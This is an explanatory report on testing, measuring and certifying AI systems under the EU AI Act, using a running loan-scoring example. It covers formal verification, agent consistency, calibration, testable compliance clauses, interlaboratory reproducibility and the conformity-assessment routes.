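Suppose the lender uses a tiny neural network with two neurons. D is the applicant's debts and I her monthly income, both in thousands of euros:

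- h₁ = the larger of 0 and D − 2I
- h₂ = the larger of 0 and D − 3I
- score = 5 + 3h₁ − 2h₂

The applicant who owes €9,000 and earns €2,400 has h₁ = 4.2 and h₂ = 1.8, so her score is 14 per cent and the lender refuses her. To test whether a small error in the form could have caused the refusal, suppose her true debts may differ from what she stated by up to €100 and her true income by up to €50.

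1. D lies between 8.9 and 9.1, and I between 2.35 and 2.45.
2. h₁ is lowest when debts are lowest and income is highest, which gives 8.9 − 4.9 = 4.0. Its highest value is 9.1 − 4.7 = 4.4.
3. In the same way, h₂ lies between 1.55 and 2.05.
4. The lowest possible score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂: 5 + 12.0 − 4.1 = 12.9.

Four lines of arithmetic show that the score stays above the limit of 10 for every combination of errors within these ranges, so none of them could have changed the refusal. Testing could not establish this, because no number of tests could cover every combination.

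The same method fails for larger errors. If debts may differ by €500 and income by €200, the calculation gives a lowest score of 9.1, which is below the limit. That score is impossible, because income would have to be high for h₁ and low for h₂ at the same time. When both neurons are active, the formula simplifies to 5 + D, so the true lowest score is 13.5 and the refusal still stands. According to ISO/IEC, a formal method can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. This result is inconclusive, because the method neither proved the claim nor found a form that disproves it.

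A more exact method considers each combination of active and inactive neurons separately. Two neurons give at most four combinations, but 100 can give about 10³⁰. Most neurons stay in one state when the input changes only slightly, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the change as well as the size of the network. By the early 2020s, researchers could prove guarantees for single images on networks with millions of parameters, provided the changes to the pixels were tiny. ISO/IEC describe scalability as a remaining problem, although formal methods apply in principle to every type of neural network.

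The lender can use the first method on its trees too. For each tree, a program finds the lowest result that any application within the range could reach, then adds up these lowest results. If the total corresponds to a score above 10 per cent, errors of that size cannot reverse the refusal.

A successful proof covers only one applicant, and another applicant with debts near the limit needs a new proof. ISO/IEC call this a local guarantee, as opposed to a global guarantee, which holds for all possible inputs. Global guarantees are easier to define for inputs with a clear meaning, such as an aircraft's speed and height, than for the pixels of a photograph. A similar difficulty arises in proofs for language models, because nobody can use a simple range of numbers to describe all the harmless ways to reword a letter.

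The proof also does not show that the refusal was right, because a network can make the same mistake about an applicant and others with similar data. It covers only the mathematical description of the network, while the software in use may round numbers differently or read the income field in the wrong currency. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection to proofs about conventional software, arguing that even a perfect proof about a design cannot rule out a mismatch between the design and the world.

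### Average success and repeated success

If its runs are independent, an agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of them has only about a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. Independence matters because an agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90 per cent, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90 per cent of tasks.

An agent that consistently fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it. Running each task once, as some benchmarks do, cannot distinguish the two. Some benchmarks report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which makes an unpredictable agent look better as k rises. This measure is useful for a programmer who can try eight versions of a piece of code and keep the one that works. For a customer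 who needs one correct refund, a more useful measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues measure repeated success with a score based on each task's success rate, p̂:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task it always completes or always fails, and 0 on a task it completes half the time. An agent that approves a refund in three out of five runs, with the same customer and policy, scores 0.04.

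Their study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding and combining information online, and on the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time. They grouped twelve measures into four dimensions.

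| Dimension | What they measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Outcomes varied for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | How much success fell after tool failures, format changes or rewording | Most models coped well with failures and new formats, but many still suffered from rewording |
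| Predictability | Whether a model's stated confidence matched its success and separated good runs from bad | Confidence matched success better in recent models, but on GAIA it separated good runs from bad no better than before |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the breaches were | The most capable models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common breach |

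Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The overall score averages the first three dimensions and excludes safety, because an average could hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and fails disastrously in the other 1 per cent.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks. Their evidence is limited to two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and their safety results depend on a language model to judge breaches. Companies have since released stronger models, which need the same tests.

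How much consistency a system needs depends on whether someone checks its work. An agent that drafts refusal letters for a loan officer can be useful at 90 per cent consistency, because she can correct the faulty letters. If the agent sends the letters without review, every failure reaches an applicant.

### Error bars on benchmark scores

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of tasks. If an agent succeeds on a share s of n independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

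± 1.96 × √( s(1 − s) / n )

For a score of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points on GAIA's 165 tasks and 15 points on the 26 tasks from τ-bench. A lead of 5 points on either benchmark could therefore be due to the choice of tasks. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Running the same 26 tasks a hundred times would measure performance on those tasks precisely but add little information about performance on others.

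The formula does not work for a perfect score, because it gives a margin of zero. The zero-failure calculation still works. By that calculation, 26 successes out of 26 support only the claim that the success rate is at least 89 per cent. Two agents are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, because the tester can ignore the tasks that both pass or both fail and look at those where their results differ.

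Error bars do not correct for a faulty answer key. Agents were much less accurate on the full τ-bench airline set, which included the faulty tasks, than on the 26 clean tasks. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant measures, and could require laboratories to report how much results vary between runs and between types of hardware. A buyer should also check what an error bar represents. Those in the study by Rabanser and colleagues show one standard error, which is about half the width of a 95 per cent margin of error.

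### Calibration

To check whether its model is calibrated, the lender might divide its 10,000 past borrowers into three groups by score.

| Score | Borrowers | Average score | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 per cent | 7,000 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Over 5 and up to 10 per cent | 1,800 | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Over 10 per cent | 1,200 | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Across all borrowers, the average score is 4.7 per cent and the default rate is 5 per cent, so the model looks well calibrated. But among the riskiest borrowers, it underestimates the default rate by 5 percentage points. Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps across groups, weighted by group size. Here it is about 1 percentage point, which also hides the large gap in the smallest group.

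A useless model can also be perfectly calibrated. If the lender gave every borrower a score equal to the overall default rate of 5 per cent, the scores would be calibrated but would not separate good borrowers from bad. Testers measure this separation, called discrimination, by pairing every defaulter with every borrower who repaid and calculating the percentage of pairs in which the defaulter has the higher score, which is 50 per cent for random scores.

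The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, so lower is better. Predicting 5 per cent for every borrower gives a score of 0.0475. The lender's model would score about 0.042 if every borrower in the table had their group's average predicted probability. A small improvement like this is normal when defaults are rare, so the model's score means little without the 0.0475 for comparison.

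The same checks apply to an agent's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a company that blocks changes to its software whenever an agent is more than 85 per cent sure of a bug. If the agent is right only 55 per cent of the time when it claims to be 90 per cent sure, the company will block many good changes. If the agent were well calibrated, the company could choose a sensible threshold, but only while the agent reviews code similar to the code used to test its calibration.

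### Measurement after release

Conditions change after release, so a test result gradually becomes less informative about current performance. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 requires organisations to regularly collect data that represents actual use and to test the network on it against the original thresholds. The frequency depends on the risk. A network that keeps learning needs tests on both new and old data, because it may improve on one while getting worse on the other.

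The lender can track some figures daily, such as the share of self-employed applicants, the number of blank fields and how often officers overrule a refusal. These figures can show a change, but not whether the scores have become less accurate. Early missed payments are more informative but arrive later, and defaults later still. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that standards distinguish what providers should monitor continuously from what needs periodic testing.

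The zero-failure formula also shows how quickly monitoring can detect a problem. If the software starts misreading one form in 100, a check of 299 forms has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. A clerk who checks every form would reach that number after 299 forms. A clerk who checks a random one in 50 would usually reach it after about 15,000, by which time the software would have misread about 150.

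Frequent checks can raise false alarms. A weekly test that wrongly signals a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a year. The lender can use a stricter limit each week, but will then take longer to notice a real decline.

Monitoring can also add to the evidence gathered before release. If clerks check 60 randomly chosen applications a week and find no misread field for a year, the lender has 3,120 successes from real use, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The record supports that claim only if the software and the mix of applicants stayed much the same all year.

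## Turning measurements into pass-or-fail criteria

The European Commission wants standards to include "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance", but only "where applicable", so drafters could decide that no such criterion suits explanations. If they do want one, "Explanations shall be accurate" is not enough, because it doesn't specify how assessors should test accuracy.

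### What a testable clause has to fix

A clause must specify six things before an assessor can apply it. The table shows how the lender might specify them for the letters that tell applicants why the model rejected their applications.

| Element | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All refusals by one version of the model in one quarter |
| Measure | Whether correcting all the reasons stated in a letter, together, brings the score to 10 per cent or below |
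| Procedure | The assessor draws 1,000 refusals at random, corrects the stated inputs, leaves the others alone and reruns the model |
| Threshold | At least 95 per cent of all refusals in the population |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |
| Consequence of failure | The lender stops using the explanation program until a repaired version passes on a fresh sample |

The procedure must also define "correcting". For example, the assessor could replace each stated input with the median among applicants approved in the previous year, unless the applicant's own value is already better. Suppose the median debt is €4,500 and the letter to the applicant who owes €9,000 gives her debts as the reason. The letter passes, because the replacement lowers her score from 14 to 8 per cent.

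Getting 950 passes out of 1,000 is not enough to show that 95 per cent of all refusals would pass. A program that works in slightly under 95 per cent of cases would reach 950 about half the time. The assessor needs the smallest number of passes, k, that a program working in exactly 95 per cent of cases would rarely reach:

P(at least k passes in 1,000, if the true rate is 0.95) ≤ 0.05

A program with a 95% chance of passing on each letter averages 950 passes on 1,000 letters, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the average gives a threshold of 961.3 passes, and the exact calculation gives 962. The program being tested may therefore fail on at most 38 of the 1,000 letters.

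This protects applicants, but providers whose programs meet the requirement can still fail the test. For example, a program that works in 96 per cent of refusals has only about a 41 per cent chance of passing, while one that works in 97 per cent has about a 94 per cent chance. A provider that is confident its program works in 96 per cent of refusals can ask for a larger sample. With 4,000 refusals, such a program would pass more than nine times in ten.

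The consequence of failure matters because a provider that can retake the test as often as it likes will eventually pass. A program that works in just under 95 per cent of cases has about a 4 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 20 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The clause should limit retests or require evidence that the provider has changed the program since the last attempt.

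### How useless letters could pass

The lender's clause excludes some bad explanations. If none of the trees uses missed payments, a letter that gives missed payments as the only reason fails, because correcting them leaves the score at 14 per cent. Under the arrears-or-debt rule, a letter to someone who has both arrears and debt must mention both.

But a provider could pass by listing every input in every letter. Correcting every input turns almost any applicant into a typical approved one, so nearly every letter would pass, but no applicant would learn anything about her own case. If the provider could choose the corrected values, it could also pass by giving everyone the single reason "income too low" and correcting each income to €50,000 a month.

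Two changes to the clause would close these gaps. It could fix the corrected values in advance, and it could require assessors to fail any letter if they can drop one of its reasons and still reverse the decision. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such choices must be justified by the setting, including the notice's form, the rules on its content and its purpose. For instance, if a notice is meant to help applicants reapply, that purpose justifies using corrected values they could realistically reach.

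Even under the improved clause, if reducing either the debts or the size of the loan would reverse a refusal, the provider can always cite whichever is less embarrassing. The clause also doesn't test whether the applicant understands the letter, or whether the model was right to refuse her, so those need separate requirements.

Explanations can work well on average but fail for a particular group. If 50 of the 1,000 sampled applicants are self-employed, all 38 permitted failures could be among them, in which case only 12 of the 50 would have received a letter that worked. The lender could set a separate threshold for each group that matters, but would need a larger sample from the small groups.

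### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues turned legal requirements into numbers in a different way, by scoring types of explanation method, such as SHAP and LIME, without testing any particular system.

1. They collected 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the ten that at least ten surveys cited.
2. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They changed every rating that ChatGPT had drafted. They assigned ratings by comparing methods with each other, so a 5 means only that a method did well among these ten.
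3. A legal expert decided which properties each part of the Act requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5.
4. They excluded methods of the wrong kind. Article 86 concerns a single decision after the event, so a method that describes only the whole model scores 0.
5. For each group of properties, they took the weighted average of the ratings, rescaled to run up to 1. The final score is the plain average of the groups.

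For Article 86, both faithfulness properties, stability and brevity are mandatory, while resistance to manipulation is partly required. SHAP's ratings are 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness and 3 for brevity, so its score is

(1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

The table shows the results of applying the same formula to the published ratings of four other methods. Anchors produces short if-then rules, RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build rules, and DiCE generates counterfactuals.

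| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, with 0.76.

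Anchors ranks second for Article 86 although it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers classify as mandatory. Averaging lets its brevity make up for this. Also, because the lowest rating is 1 and ratings are divided by 5, a method still earns 0.2 for a property it does not have. If a method instead needed at least 3 out of 5 on every mandatory property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would pass.

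Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings did not change. The rankings are more sensitive to changes in the ratings. One point less for including all relevant inputs would have lowered Anchors' score to 0.64 and dropped it from second place to fifth, and experts could easily differ by a point. SHAP's rating of 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation is also debatable, because Slack and colleagues hid a model's reliance on gender from SHAP for most applicants.

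The scores could at most help a lender shortlist methods. The lender's own program might still use SHAP with a poor baseline or contain a bug.

Walke, Bennek and Winkler also found it hard to derive measures from the Act. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Explainability Requirements of the AI Act* (2023), studied the legal texts before the Act's adoption and concluded that the rules on explainability were too abstract to point to specific metrics. They proposed a classification of metrics, covering both the technical system and the people around it, that an assessor can use to organise possible measures, whereas Sovrano and colleagues go on to weight the properties and produce a ranking. An earlier paper, *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), instead listed requirements for any suitable metric, such as that it should work for every type of model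 and focus on risk.

A single score per method is also unlikely to work for every law. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) derived requirements from several legal bases and found that each basis required different properties. Existing methods did not fully meet these requirements, especially on correctness.

### Requirements on process and on results

A standard can set a process requirement, which makes the provider choose and justify a suitable measure and threshold, or a results requirement, which makes the provider reach a stated number. The Commission's request permits both, since it describes harmonised standards as performance-based but also allows specifications based on processes or methods.

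The main argument for process requirements is that no single number suits every system. The JRC brief accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, but says they should ensure that the ones providers choose are demonstrably appropriate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work".

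Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. If a hospital uses it to replace dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, it should perform better than the dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, lower performance may be enough. Whether the software should pass could therefore depend on how a clinic uses it.

Critics of process requirements can reply that these let providers choose their own pass marks. Two lenders could use the same model, set thresholds of 80 and 95 per cent for their explanations, each write a careful justification, and both comply. An applicant at the first lender would be four times as likely to receive reasons that don't work. It is also much easier for an assessor to check that a justification exists than to judge whether it is good.

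Requirements on results avoid this problem. Everyone can see the threshold, a regulator can rerun the test, and a buyer can compare products. A small provider also saves the cost of justifying its own threshold. Such requirements can work well when people agree on what to measure, as they do for bicycle helmets.

One argument against numeric thresholds is that they can create false confidence when people don't agree on the measure. A provider could score almost perfectly on the lender's first clause by listing every input, and its useless letters would then meet a legal threshold. A threshold that is too low may also become the level everyone aims for.

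Bisconti and Galisai propose general tests with thresholds set by sector, which would combine the two approaches. A medical standard might set minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system detects) and specificity, and require confidence estimates to be calibrated for each demographic group. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, a standard could require providers to release a system in stages, with monitoring for early signs of harm.

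This arrangement seems the most workable for reliability, but it moves the dispute about thresholds to the sector committees without resolving it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that more specialised standards will settle questions of value, because European standards bodies usually avoid such questions. They expect the harmonised standard on accuracy to support mainly procedural compliance, leaving the difficult choices to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies.

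Drafters could start on a similar combination for explainability now. A standard could specify the six elements that every provider must declare, prohibit tests that padded explanations can pass, and require the provider to publish its threshold. A credit-sector document could add a minimum threshold once several lenders have published results. The JRC brief supports part of this, since it calls for verifiable requirements and warns against large numbers of abstract ones.

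### Value choices inside an accuracy threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a model counts as accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Each choice affects who is harmed by the model's errors.

Suppose the lender compares its existing model, A, with an alternative, B, on the same 10,000 past borrowers as before.

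| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters the model would accept | 200 | 150 |
| Good borrowers the model would refuse | 900 | 1,500 |
| Statistical accuracy | 89% | 83.5% |

Model A has the higher statistical accuracy because that metric counts both kinds of error equally. Model B avoids 50 defaults but refuses 600 more good borrowers, so it is the better choice if one default does more harm than 12 wrongful refusals. The lender can estimate how much it loses on a default, but its accounts don't record how much a refusal harms the applicant. Whoever picks the metric decides how much the applicant's loss counts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people reject any single exchange rate between such harms.

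Combining several metrics into one score hides these choices, so the paper favours reporting them separately. The provider then has to set a threshold for each metric and decide which ones to make strict. This still requires balancing the metrics against each other, but an outsider can see how the provider did it.

Measurement involves a similar choice about whom the test data represent. A sample can match the population by sex and by ethnicity and still include too few Black women to show how well the system works for them. The Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures for specific groups on whom a provider intends to use the system, but someone still has to decide which groups to examine.

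A threshold needs a point of comparison, and the obvious one is a person doing the same job. The provider has to decide whether to use an average loan officer or the best one. It also has to say whether the measured result or the lower end of its confidence interval must exceed the threshold. The lender's explanation clause requires 950 passes if the measured result is used, and 962 if the lower end is used.

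The 95 per cent threshold in that clause is also a value judgement. If the lender refuses 40,000 people a year, the clause allows up to 2,000 letters whose reasons would not reverse the decision. No calculation can show whether that is acceptable, though the cost of improving the program and the harm from a wrong letter are relevant.

### Would two laboratories reach the same verdict?

Bisconti and Galisai argue that independent laboratories must be able to run a standard's tests with similar outcomes. Differences between samples can be enough to prevent this. If the lender's program works in 96 per cent of refusals and two laboratories each draw their own 1,000, they will reach opposite verdicts about 48 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent, this falls to about 12 per cent. Larger samples make disagreement less likely. Giving both laboratories the same sample does too, but it would hide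 how much the verdict depends on which refusals are drawn.

Settings that a standard leaves open can cause worse disagreements. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) ran a form of deletion test on three explanation methods, using images of handwritten digits. Researchers commonly remove the top-ranked pixels by blurring them or replacing them with random noise, and a lower result is better.

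| Explanation method | Pixels replaced with noise | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP, which traces a network's output back through its layers, ranked last when pixels were replaced with noise and first when they were blurred. If a standard set a limit of 22 without specifying how to remove the pixels, a laboratory using noise would pass saliency maps and fail LRP, while one using blur would do the opposite, even though both followed common practice.

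Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched the accepted settings for the one that most favoured a chosen method. As a defence, they proposed ranking methods across many settings instead of one. This makes a comparison harder to manipulate, but a ranking cannot show whether even the best method is good enough. A standard could instead fix the setting, or require methods to pass under every setting on a published list.

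If the standard also leaves the choice of measure open, laboratories have even more room to disagree. *DocXEval* (2026) compared faithfulness measures on models that process documents. Some correlated moderately with each other, but infidelity and a measure called monotonicity did not correlate with the rest. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that results depend partly on how closely a measure resembles the method it tests. Occlusion, which explains an image by covering patches of it, did well on a measure that also alters whole regions and worse on measures that alter pixels in small steps.

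Performance tests have similar problems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions for language models, and found that 98 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. The eight organisations that reported results sometimes gave different scores for the same model. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of assurance in public services, the same threshold flagged very different shares of outputs in different configurations, although problems in extracting the scores limit this finding.

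None of these studies had several laboratories test the same system using the same written procedure. Other industries use such interlaboratory comparisons to measure how much results vary, and a standards committee could do the same before setting a threshold. It could send the lender's model and letters, along with the draft clause, to five laboratories. If their pass rates differed by more than sampling error can explain, the draft would need more detail.

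Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply a ready-made software environment in which others can rerun the tests. For systems whose outputs vary, they define reproducibility as stable measured properties, even if the outputs themselves differ. For example, a language model could write different refusal letters in two laboratories and still achieve the same pass rate in both.

Laboratories also need a rule for cases they cannot test. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) fixes the criteria and their weights before testing and reports coverage separately from the shares that pass, fail or remain undetermined. Suppose 60 of the lender's 1,000 letters are too vague for an assessor to know which input to correct, and 910 of the other 940 pass. The program passes with 96.8 per cent if the laboratory drops the vague letters, but fails with 91 per cent if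 it counts them as failures. They should count as failures here because a vague letter is also useless to the applicant.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

The Commission wants standards to reflect how the Act's requirements depend on each other, and the JRC brief says they should capture trade-offs explicitly. If more explainable models are less accurate, a standard that sets thresholds for both could require a combination that nobody can achieve.

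Adding a post-hoc explanation program does not change the model's scores, so it does not reduce accuracy. Accuracy could fall if the lender replaced the model with one that people can read. Suppose the lender's trees catch 300 of 500 defaulters, and a scorecard that refuses equally many good borrowers catches 285. The trees catch 40 defaulters that the scorecard misses, and the scorecard catches 25 that the trees miss. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8 per cent of the time, so the lender has only weak evidence that the scorecard is worse.

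*Towards Quantifying Compliance with the EU AI Act* applied 22 metrics to one type of neural network on three standard tasks and found that accurate models do not necessarily meet compliance expectations. High accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model meets the other requirements. Because the study covered only one type of model, it cannot show how much less accurate a readable model would have been.

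Whether the lender faces a trade-off therefore depends largely on what the explainability threshold measures. Under the clause about reversing refusals, the trees can do as well as a scorecard, because a program can rerun them with different combinations of corrections until it finds a short list that reverses the refusal. This mainly takes computing time. If the standard instead required loan officers to follow the whole calculation, several hundred trees would fail however accurate they were.

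In that case, the accuracy threshold would determine whether any model could pass. The scorecard catches 57 per cent of defaulters and the trees 60 per cent. The lender could use the scorecard if the minimum were 55 per cent, but at 59 per cent neither model would pass, because the scorecard would fail on accuracy and the trees on explainability. Drafters should therefore try both thresholds on the same models before fixing either. They should also keep the two thresholds separate, since a combined score would let high accuracy make up for explanations that nobody can use.

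## How conformity is assessed and by whom

Once a standard sets a threshold, someone has to check whether a particular system meets it and take responsibility for the result. EU law calls this conformity assessment, which means demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. A provider can do the assessment alone or involve an outside body, and the AI Act specifies which procedure applies to each kind of high-risk system.

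### The steps of an assessment

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, divides the work into steps. For the lender's clause on refusal letters, they might look like this:

1. Selection: the assessor decides which version of the model to examine and draws 1,000 refusals at random.
2. Determination: the assessor corrects the reasons stated in each letter, reruns the model and counts the letters that pass.
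3. Review and decision: a colleague who did not run the test checks that the evidence is complete, and decides whether at least 962 letters passed.
4. Attestation: the assessor issues a statement that the program meets the requirement. A provider's own statement is a declaration, and an outside body's is usually a certificate.
5. Surveillance: the assessor repeats some of these steps later, because the lender may have retrained the model.

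Assessors gather evidence in several ways, which need different skills. Each has its own international standard for the organisations that do it.

| Activity | What it would establish about the lender | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a management system | Whether staff follow the lender's procedures for testing and correcting its models | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Testing | How many of 1,000 letters give reasons that would reverse the refusal | ISO/IEC 17025 |
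| Inspection | Whether, in an expert's judgement, the documents describe the model fully and support the lender's claims | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Certifying a product | Whether this version of the model meets all the requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |

In each EU country, a single national accreditation body checks assessors against these standards. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), from the German accreditation body, point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that accreditation for auditing management systems does not make an assessor competent to assess a technical system, and that inspection bodies are not competent to assess quality management. For assessments under the AI Act, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the product standard, ISO/IEC 17065, because the assessor has to examine technical documents as well as the provider's organisation.

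### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A provider may show its customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers the organisation's processes, so it does not show that any particular system is explainable or reliable.

Suppose the lender's procedure requires it to set a target pass rate for its refusal letters, test them every year and investigate any shortfall. It sets the target at 50 per cent, 55 per cent of the letters pass, and the auditor finds the records in order. The lender could keep its certificate even though 45 per cent of the letters give reasons that, if addressed, would not reverse the decision.

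An AI management system certificate still has some value, because a lender that keeps records and investigates failures is more likely to notice when a retrained model gets worse. A buyer can also ask whether the certifier meets ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that audit and certify such systems.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In early 2026, CEN and CENELEC consulted their members on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC reported that the two organisations did not intend to harmonise it. EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, has that role.

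### The two routes in the AI Act

Under internal control, the provider assesses itself. According to the text in DATUREX's *Annex VI*, it verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring after release match the documentation.

On the other route, the provider applies to a notified body, an outside assessor that an EU state has designated. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality management system.

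| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as software that recognises banned football fans by their faces | A choice of either route if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise a notified body |
| The other uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | Internal control |
| Products covered by certain EU product laws, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

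Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself, for example when standards are missing. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a biometrics provider must use a notified body if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist, or if it applied only part of a standard. If the Commission accepts a standard with a restriction, the notified body needs to assess only the restricted part.

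Biometrics providers, such as a company selling face recognition to football stadiums, have to use a notified body until there are standards for the AI system itself, covering matters such as accuracy and human oversight. EN 18286 does not change this, because it covers the provider's organisation, and the choice of route depends on standards for the system.

A lender that provides a credit-scoring system assesses its conformity through internal control, whether or not standards exist. If standards are missing, the lender has less guidance on accuracy and explanations, and still no outside assessor.

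### Products that contain AI

For regulated products, the original Act relied on procedures that legislators had mostly written without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures and found that several examine the product but not the provider's quality management. They argue that this is inadequate for opaque or continuously learning systems, because an assessor cannot fully predict such a system's behaviour from a single inspection, and how the provider handles unexpected behaviour also matters.

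The European Commission's draft added an assessment of quality management but dropped the Act's rules on examining and testing the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could then pass based only on an assessment of their maker's organisation. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), requires assessment of both the quality management system and the AI system, and adds surveillance of the quality management system.

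AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the law governing that product requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices do not need one, even in classes where mass-produced devices do. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the high-risk rules therefore do not cover AI that serves as a safety component in such a device.

The 2026 regulation also moved machinery, including driverless warehouse trucks, out of this arrangement. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

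### Dates and drafts

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they did this because standards and national preparations were late.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that starts using its model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years. The regulation gives no example of a significant change, so a lender that retrains its model every year cannot be sure how long the exemption will last.

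EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. The public enquiry on the draft closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments. ETUC reported that the draft failed the vote because too few national members supported it and those members represented too small a share of the population. The committee revised the text, a formal vote closed on 11 June, and CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the Act.

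Publishing a standard does not by itself give it legal effect. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

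A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system, but only as far as the standard covers the law. The lender has no such presumption for accuracy, robustness, transparency or human oversight, so it has to justify its choices there from the general wording of the Act.

The standard has to be bought, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes opening pages of the October 2025 draft for free. These pages define quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. The headings cover verification and validation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release, and serious incidents. An annex covers consulting people about fundamental rights.

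Standards for the other nine areas in the Commission's request were less advanced when their status was last reported:

| Draft | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission in February, before public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In public enquiry |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias, and the quality of datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
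| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Still in development in July |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Still in development in July |

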